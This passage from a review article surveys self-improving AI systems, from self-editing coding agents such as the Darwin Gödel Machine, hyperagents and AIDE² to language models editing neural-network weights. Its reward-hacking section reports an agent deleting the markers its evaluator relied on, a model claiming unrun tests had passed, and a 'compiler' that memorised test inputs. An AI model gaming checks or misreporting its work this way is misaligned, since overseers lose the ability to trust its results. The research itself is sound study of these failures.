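| Second test for everything that passes | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% | 66 |

The better test makes the accepted changes more reliable than the better proposals do. A second test also adds little work, because only the 67 changes that passed the first one need it. Suppose each real improvement raises a system's performance by one point and each change accepted by mistake lowers it by half a point. The starting case then loses 6.5 points per 1,000 proposals. Adding the second test turns this loss into a gain of about 15 points, even though the proposer's foresight and self-knowledge have not improved.

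But a better test doesn't make real improvements more common. The loop with better proposals finds five times as many real improvements for the same number of tests, which matters a lot if each test is a long training run. The second test helps this much only if the two tests err independently. If a change passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as in reward hacking, it will pass the same test every time.

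### Which tests support improvement

Some kinds of test are much harder to fool than others. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that improvement loops use, from the most reliable to the least:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept an invalid result.
2. Execution feedback comes from running the program, for example against a set of tests or a benchmark. It is reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass every test.
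3. Learned judges are models that score other models' work. They are limited by their own competence, and a system can learn to please them.
4. Intrinsic signals come from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Chen and colleagues found that, across the papers they surveyed, systems with signals higher on this list had shown stronger self-improvement. They describe this as a qualitative pattern and did not measure it. Research groups also tend to use strong signals in mathematics and programming, where progress may be easier for other reasons. The pattern is still relevant to self-knowledge because the weakest signals are the ones that depend on it. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy would provide a better signal, so the ranking partly reflects how well calibrated current models are.

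Two studies in the survey show the problems at the bottom of the list. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made it rise again. Tan and colleagues found that when models reward themselves according to their confidence, they reinforce the mistakes they are most sure of.

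An outside signal can also help a system detect that its usual test has stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, candidates set record scores on the system's own development test but did no better on the external target. The system then treated a high development score as evidence against a candidate. This required it to understand its test, which it could do by comparing the two sets of scores, without introspective access.

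All of these signals require someone to have already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can have an accurate evaluator and keep improving its answers to a question that is no longer worth answering. The ability to judge research proposals can be partly tested, but in one benchmark of 1,099 proposals, all twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about whether the research was sound. The success of AlphaEvolve and the training-script loops is therefore weaker evidence about research where choosing the question is the hard part.

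### Biological evolution as a precedent

Evolution is the oldest example of improvement by search. Mutations arise without regard to their effects, and survival and reproduction test them. This process had no model of anything, yet it produced human brains, which can design computers. Evolution is therefore a counterexample to the claim that improvement requires foresight or introspection in principle. It does not show that improvement can happen without a self-description, because organisms pass on their DNA, much as von Neumann's machine passes on a copy of its own description.

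The main objection is the amount of time and testing such a search requires. Evolution took more than three billion years and tested vast numbers of organisms in parallel. A laboratory cannot test nearly as many complete successors, because each one takes weeks or months to train. It has to rely on small, quick trials and hope that the results carry over to full-size models, as about 20 of Karpathy's 700 changes did on a modest scale. The human case is also weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds, because intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced them, even if it fails to produce intelligence on nearly every planet where life begins.

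A research loop has some advantages over evolution. Natural selection favored intelligence only where it helped reproduction, whereas a laboratory can test directly for the ability it wants. It can also start from existing AI systems and use language models to propose changes. But evolution is a striking precedent because its changes arose blindly, and using language models gives that up. The practical case for doing without self-knowledge therefore rests more on systems like AlphaEvolve than on biology.

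Human technology has advanced far faster than human genes. Engineers can predict what many designs will do before building them, and they have some idea which of their own judgements to check. The faster pace fits the weaker claim that self-knowledge speeds up improvement, but engineers' knowledge of what they build could explain it equally well.

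## Experiments: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and the training-script loops mostly improve something other than the agent that proposes the changes, but researchers have also built coding agents that edit themselves. In these experiments, the language model stays fixed and the agent rewrites the scaffold (the code around the model). The agent can read all of that code, so it has a description of the part of itself that it changes. An edit that makes the agent a better programmer may also improve its next edit, which would make the loop recursive.

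### Earlier self-editing programs

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace the idea back to programs such as EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could generate, change and test. Its success depended heavily on its user, who in effect served as its external evaluator by interpreting the results and removing unproductive rules by hand.

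STOP, a system from 2024, applied a language model to the same problem. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, an "improver" program takes another program and a scoring function, tries to raise the program's score, and is then given its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round when the underlying model was GPT-4 and fell when it was a weaker model. Applying an improver to itself therefore works only if the model is good enough for its edits to help more than they harm.

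STOP worked only on small algorithmic problems. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started from a general coding agent called SICA. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the records of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and implements it. A formula ranks the agents, with test scores counting for half and cost and speed for a quarter each. Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass tests that it cannot see. Progress was uneven, and the success rate fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13.

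SICA improved little on mathematics and science questions. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which already did well alone. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and lowered its score. If so, SICA would have made fewer useless edits had it known what o3-mini could already do, although the test scores eventually showed this too.

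### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on the best agent so far, so it may get stuck if that agent is a dead end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of agents and allowed any of them to produce the next version. Their system replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It begins with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

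1. **Choose a parent.** The search program picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. **Diagnose a weakness.** A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
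4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Update the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. After nine working children, its advantage is almost gone. This pushes the search towards agents that it has not yet explored.

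The second step matters most for self-knowledge. The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but an appendix explains that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses them and identifies the weakness to fix. The prompt for o1 also includes the tests that the parent could not see and their results. The agent that carries out the repair runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental reason why an agent could not diagnose itself.

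### Scores, and where the gains came from

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Many of the changes were practical. One agent gained a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the entire file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a second model call to choose the best.

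Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | New agents still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

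*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) concludes from these results that the system's recursion matters, because otherwise a fixed editor should have done about as well. The fixed editor did fall behind, but it still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 compared with 24 on the Polyglot sample, so more than half of the improvement did not require a self-improving editor. Removing the archive lowered performance much more, because a single bad edit then made every later edit harder.

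The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra spending. *Dalek* reports a broader comparison by other researchers, who gave automatic scaffold improvement and simpler methods the same budget. Improving the scaffold did not consistently beat letting the original agent use more computation on each task.

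The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Edits that only compensated for quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be unlikely to help other models this much, so these edits seem to reflect general knowledge about how to build a coding agent. The Polyglot scaffold, which evolved with o3-mini running the tests, transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of its gains may therefore have been specific to o3-mini.

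### Self-application is different from self-knowledge

In the fixed-editor comparison, the original agent edits the chosen parent instead of the parent editing itself. Under the published algorithm, nothing else about the round changes, so the editor can still read the parent's full code and work from a diagnosis of its failures. But it lacks the better tools that later agents acquired. The result therefore does not show that a system improves faster when it knows itself.

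Those tools could explain the gap even if the agents did not differ in self-knowledge. An agent that has to overwrite whole files is more likely to damage its successor than one that can replace a single line. Consistent with this, 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the system with the fixed editor.

To measure the value of self-knowledge, researchers would have to keep the editor's tools the same and vary the information it has about itself. They could, for instance, withhold its logs, replace them with another agent's, or label its own code as someone else's. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to one useful test because o1, rather than the agent itself, makes the diagnosis. The agent still improved, so privileged access was not necessary for improvement at this level. To find out whether privileged access would have helped, researchers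 would need a version in which the agent diagnosed itself as skillfully as o1 did.

### Why the current score can mislead

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would have lost that lineage. An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks now, but a self-improving loop also needs an estimate of how good the agent's descendants will be. These can easily differ. For example, one agent might score well by relying on many special cases that make its code hard to edit, while another might score slightly lower but have a clean design that later versions can build on.

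The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed around this difference. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the method. Instead of ranking an agent by its own score, the search program pools the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose that two agents have three children each, and that every agent attempts 20 tasks:

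| | Own result | Children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 10 of 20 | 4, 5 and 6 of 20 | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Agent Y | 8 of 20 | 9, 10 and 11 of 20 | 38 of 80 (48%) |

A search based only on current scores would choose X, but Y has better pooled results. A clade with few results might look good or bad by chance, so the program uses Thompson sampling instead of always choosing the highest average. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and expands the one with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with less evidence, so new clades can still be chosen.

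Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this clade measure could simulate a Gödel machine. Accurate information about how a system's descendants will perform could therefore replace the original machine's proofs. Real systems can only estimate the measure. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search program is guided by estimates based on test results, so the agents themselves don't need estimates of their own potential.

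Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared the two systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, starting from an agent that solved 60.0% of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's main advantage was speed, since it took a little over a third as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine in the configurations they used.

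### Hyperagents: making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, which is plausible because editing its own scaffold is a coding task. The assumption fails for an agent that writes poetry, since getting better at poetry would not help it rewrite its code. The system also relies on a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test logs into instructions.

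In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work being tested, and a meta agent, which proposes and writes changes to agents. The meta agent can change either part, including its own procedure for making changes. Its first prompt just tells it to modify any part of the code. It can see earlier versions, their test results and the number of rounds left. The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

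On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The differences were larger on two tasks other than ordinary coding: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's performance as it learns to move. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

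| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Being able to edit the meta agent clearly helped, but the zeros in the paper-review column make the difference in ability look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, even though its language model could make some sensible judgements about papers. Part of the early gain came from learning how to submit an answer. Having a person adapt the procedure was also a good substitute for letting the agent edit it. Hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but the differences were not statistically significant.

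### Whether the agents became better improvers

A high score after many rounds could mean that the meta agent improved, or just that the search had time to find a good task agent. To separate these explanations, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved agents from the paper and robot tasks to an unfamiliar one, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and measured the gain.

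| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never seen a mathematics-grading task. The same test on agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain. This is good evidence that the hyperagents had learned a general skill at improving agents.

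The effect may be large partly because the starting grader again scored zero for using the wrong format, and a meta agent that had already learned to fix such problems would have a large advantage. When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader that already worked, 200 rounds with an experienced meta agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. In another experiment, they let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds. Experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and inexperienced ones 0.610, which was not a significant difference. So the earlier experience saved a good deal of time but did not clearly lead to a better final grader. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

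### Are the records a self-model?

The hyperagents added two features that look like self-knowledge. One is a performance tracker, a short program that records each version's score. It compares the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five, so the meta agent can check whether recent changes are helping.

The other is a memory file, where the meta agent writes down its interpretation of the scores. In one entry from the paper-review task, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but better balanced. In a later entry, it wrote that version 66 had fallen to 52% accuracy and accepted 94% of papers, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the version before. The meta agent then wrote stricter rejection rules and set a target of 62–64% accuracy for the next version.

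The records describe what the agents can do and which mistakes they make, so they are a form of capability self-knowledge. They count as a self-model if the system includes its files as well as its language model. The language model's weights never change during the run, so anything the system learns about itself has to be stored outside the model.

The records come from observing the agents' outputs, not from introspection, so another model could read the same files and draw the same conclusions. They can also be wrong. If each evaluation used about 100 papers, the difference between 63% and 61% is only two papers, which could easily be luck. The jump in the acceptance rate from 53% to 94% is far too large to be luck, but the meta agent's explanation for it is a guess that only further tests could confirm.

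It is also unclear how much the records helped. After examining the agents' code and notes, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to features such as memory and tracking. The experiment with a fixed meta agent does not isolate the effect of the records, because it blocks every improvement to the editing procedure at once. A more direct test would delete the records, or replace some of them with false ones, and leave everything else unchanged. Slower progress would then show that an accurate record of the system's own past is useful. The agent itself may not need to hold that record, since in the Huxley-Gödel Machine the search program holds it.

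### AIDE²: who edits whom

Coding tests are only a rough guide to whether an agent can do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tries to improve a research agent directly. An outer loop rewrites the agent, and an inner loop runs it on research problems, including training models, designing heuristic algorithms and improving other agents' scaffolds. The agent being tested sees one set of scores as it works, but the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if it raises the average score on separate, hidden data. Every version gets the same budget for each problem, so none can do better just by using a larger one.

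In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that the company behind the project, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
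|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, though its lead over the human-built agent on FML-Bench was well within the margin of error. One of its main changes was to explore several strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far. Another was to replace the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made some prompts about 50 times smaller. It also gained a simple memory of its own failures. When at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs, it adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts. As with the hyperagents' records, no experiment isolated the effect of this memory.

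In the process the paper calls recursive self-improvement, each accepted agent became the starting point for the next rewrite. Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting throughout the eight days, while the agents it edited had different scaffolds and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The result is strong evidence that one AI system can improve a different one, but much weaker evidence of recursion, because the improvements never reached the agent doing the rewriting.

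Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" of whether a better research agent is also better at improving agents. The evolved agent accepted at step 47 served as the editor in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent served as the editor in three others. All six runs began with the same agent to improve. The average final scores were 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. Runs with the evolved editor got close to their final scores in about 20 steps instead of 40, but results varied too much between runs to show that it was faster. Better research agents may be better at improving agents, but this experiment could not confirm it.

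### Improving by reading the code

All these loops use task scores to decide which agents to build on, but ELITE, which Ren, Rong and colleagues developed, does not. A language model reads the current agent's code, looks for limitations and proposes several improvements. The system applies each improvement to a separate copy of that code. The model then compares the resulting programs, decides which changes would work well together, and writes one successor that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the successor runs and can use its tools, but nobody tests whether it solves tasks better until the process ends.

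ELITE raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. It scored less than one task below the Darwin Gödel Machine and took about a ninth of the time. This is the clearest case here of a self-description being useful. For this kind of improvement, reading the code well was almost as good as measuring performance.

ELITE's judgements are about software, and an equally able model could make them about someone else's agent, so they don't show that the agent needed to understand itself in any deeper sense. The system reads the scaffold but learns nothing directly about the weights. It also still needed some tests. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the checks that each program still worked, performance collapsed. Apparently, even a model that can judge which designs are promising makes enough mistakes to break its successors.

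### Reward hacking in self-improvement loops

Zhang, Hu and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a specific fault. The fault was that, with very long prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that software tests had passed when it had not run them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the model copied those markers into its ordinary text, the evaluator counted an imaginary tool use. One evolved agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect score after two modifications without fixing it. That agent had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the evaluator could no longer detect imaginary tool uses.

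The agents couldn't see the evaluator's code, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when they could. But part of the detection system was inside the scaffold, where the agent could edit it. A self-description was enough for this, because the agent needed access to the code that produced the evidence against it but didn't need to understand why its model hallucinated tool use. An agent's access to its own code therefore makes both real and false improvements easier.

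Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far coding agents' visible scores can drift from their real performance. *SpecBench* contains 30 large programming projects, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features. A hidden set tests the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The measure of reward hacking is

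gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes made the worst ones larger. Some of the gap comes from failures to make the parts of a program work together. Other cases were plainly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs and did not compile anything.

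These agents were building other software, but the same problem applies when the software is an agent. A loop that kept whatever passed the visible tests could build on such false gains for many rounds. AIDE²'s hidden scores are meant to prevent this, and they changed which rewrites were kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the current agent on the visible data.

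AIDE²'s agents also became less prone to reward hacking as the run went on. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up the kernels that neural networks use, then checked whether each faster kernel still helped in a complete training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster alone but lost over half of that speedup in the full program or crashed it. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

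The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for this and kernel tasks were not part of the loop. With 38 cases, it corresponds to a fall from 21 to 12. The measure does not distinguish deliberate exploitation from a kernel that works badly outside the test, so the agents may have become more careful engineers rather than more honest ones. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is an instruction the final agent includes whenever it asks for code: hidden data will decide the score, so the solution should be robust.

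The same agent also changed how one of the hidden tests ran. The scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The evolved agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken test when it could have exploited it. The repair was reasonable, but code written by the loop still affected the loop's own evaluator, which keeping the evaluator external is supposed to prevent.

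## Experiments: models that edit neural network weights

Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds leave the language model inside them unchanged. Developers normally change that model's weights by training it. A training algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce an error, and nobody has to know what any particular weight does. In November 2026, several research groups instead tried having a language model inspect a network for faults and write new values into its weights.

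In one of these experiments, the model edited its own weights. Of the experiments on self-improvement, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky's seed AI, which understands and rewrites its own code.

### How a model edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked each of four open language models to get better at competition mathematics by editing its own weights. The models, all from the Qwen3.5 family, have 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B).

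A session starts with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded answers, along with the share that ran out of tokens, the pieces of words in which a model writes. In each later turn, the model explains its reasoning briefly and takes one of three actions:

- It runs Python code that reads the weights or saves new values for them.
- It answers practice problems with the unedited weights, the edited weights or both. If it uses both, each version gets the same problems and the same random seeds, which makes this a paired test.
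- It reads hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, for texts that it chooses.

The model can run code up to 200 times and take the other two actions up to 20 times in total. The software blocks any code that calculates gradients or runs a training algorithm. The edits apply only to the copy that the model tests, so the model doing the editing stays the same throughout the session.

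The researchers also supplied a small function for a common type of edit:

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

W is a matrix that a layer uses to add to the hidden state, u is a direction in the hidden state, and α sets the strength of the edit. If α is 0.05, the layer adds 5% less along u and the same amount in every other direction. For example, if hidden states differ along u between unfinished and finished answers, the model can weaken that difference.

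In a later version of the procedure, the software tested the final edit on 256 reserved problems that the model could not read. The model saw this external measurement before deciding whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

### Eight attempts by the 27B model

Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions that used this check. The 27B model withdrew in five of them. The last column shows the change from the starting accuracy of 57.2% on 490 problems that no session had used.

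| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Gain on 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed decay rates in 1 and 9 layers, then withdrew | 0.2 each | – |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting slightly in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

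Each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the accuracy of the model in use rose from 57.2% to 63.8% without ever falling. But the experiment was not recursive, because the eight sessions were separate attempts at the same task, each starting from the original weights, and no improved model went on to edit itself.

The steady rise also depended on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% when session 2's edit replaced session 8's. The check would not have prevented this, because it ranked session 2's edit well above session 8's. The check allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384, so the two may have favored different edits.

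Both successful edits were meant to help the model finish its answers. In an earlier session, the model saw that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens but 96% of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it was too wordy or too slow to reach an answer. This is accurate capability self-knowledge, but the model got it by reading its test results. Session 8's edit cut the share of unfinished answers in the final evaluation from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point drop is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, so most of the improvement probably came from finishing more often.

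### From a wrong guess to a repair

When an edit to an undamaged model fails, the editor may have missed a fault, or there may have been nothing an edit could fix. To rule out the second explanation, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They replaced eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random values 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's normal ones. The damaged copy solved none of the mathematics problems. The editor was the undamaged 27B model, but it could see only the damaged copy through its tools. The researchers told it that some values were corrupted, but not which ones or how.

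The model first read the copy's hidden states, whose values grew from about 0.5 at the first layer to about 225 at the last. It guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers and edited those, but its tests showed no improvement. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other.

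The model had now found the fault, but it also wrongly concluded that nearly all the layers were corrupted. It first capped weights at five times the median in layers 30 and 0, which made more answers run out of tokens. It then raised the cap to 15 times the median and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others in layers 0 to 10. In the next test, the copy solved 25% of the problems. The results got worse after one more change, so the model removed that change and submitted the rest.

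The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, and the undamaged model solved 58.5%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. With only the other 19 changes, it solved one problem. The model's misdiagnosis of the damage as widespread therefore lowered the copy's score by about 22 points. The repair also raised accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model, although the session had used no questions about images.

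The editor was running on the intact originals of the damaged rows, so it could have written the original values back if running on weights gave a model access to their values. Instead, it capped the random values, which left them uncorrelated with the originals. This does not prove that the model couldn't recall its weights, because nobody asked it to. But the repair relied on measurements that an engineer could make on any network.

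### What went wrong in the smaller models

The 2B model's output described it as a text model without weights that it could edit. This false belief about itself would stop any attempt at self-editing. But about 90% of the code it wrote also failed to run, so correcting the belief would probably not have been enough.

The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the unedited model solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. The 4B model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not show any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. While trying to repair the damaged copy of itself, it printed the spread of values in each matrix. The values in the damaged matrix were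 about eight times as spread out as those in any other, but the model did not mention this.

All four models had the same kinds of information about themselves, but the 27B model used it better. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale improved "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The 27B model's early guesses about where to edit were often wrong, even after it had read the hidden states, but it succeeded because it tested them and dropped the ones that failed.

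There is limited evidence that self-editing emerges with scale. Fan and colleagues report one session of each smaller model working on its own weights, and many more for the 27B model. When the 27B model worked with the same answer length as the others, it also withdrew its edit. The clearest difference under equal conditions is that the 27B model acted on its test results throughout the session, while the 4B model did so only at the end and the 9B model never did.

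### Outsiders editing other networks

Fan and colleagues' experiment followed one in which a model edited the weights of a different model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

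Astra's edit has the same form as the function that Fan and colleagues later supplied. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out from the published weights that Astra had applied the edit to parts of two matrices with α = 6. This multiplies their output along u by −5, reversing and strengthening the signal. In session 2, the 27B model edited its own weights with α = 5. The 27B model and Astra, an outsider, therefore arrived at the same kind of edit for the same kind of failure, though the 27B model had a ready-made function for it.

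Takehi and colleagues also showed that Astra could sometimes tell what a network does from its weights. Without tools, it identified a network of 17,253 weights as a player of the video game Breakout. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, cautions that the eight experiments in the post vary in strength, with some resting on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the prompt for the game networks labelled what each input represented. Astra failed to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered its users. It succeeded once it could see the models' attention patterns, which show which parts of a text a model draws on as it runs. The paper warns that a helpful edit "may have been found by search rather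 than by understanding".

Outside editors depend on tests to tell whether their edits help. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 sessions in which Astra edited the 0.8B and 9B Qwen models. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that its edits helped. Three sessions with the same model and the same mathematics task produced gains of 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. On the 9B model, which already solved 97.7% of the MATH-500 problems, score changes on seven benchmarks ranged from −1.11 to +3.03 points.

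This 9B model destroyed its own accuracy in Fan and colleagues' experiment, whereas Astra, a much more capable outsider, edited it without serious harm. The comparison is rough because Astra had more test runs and worked on different tasks, but working on itself did not make up for the 9B model's weaker skills.

In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), who also ran the self-editing study, had several independent Astra sessions repair the 0.8B and 2B models' failures on questions about images. Each editor received only the symptoms, as 512 answers that showed how the model failed. The software then chose among the edits by testing them on 1,000 questions that no editor had seen. Editors that were told only to raise accuracy, without seeing these answers, mostly made no edit. They also had fewer test runs, so the lack of answers may not explain the whole difference. The result suggests that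 accurate information about a system's failures is valuable to whoever edits it. Here, the software collected that information and an outside editor used it.

*Keel* combined a weight edit with budget forcing, which stops the model's reasoning near the token limit and prompts it for an answer. On the 2B model, the combination raised average accuracy over six image benchmarks from 65.2% to 72.3%. Budget forcing alone reached 71.3%, so most of the gain was available without the edit.

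### Stopping loops and adding skills

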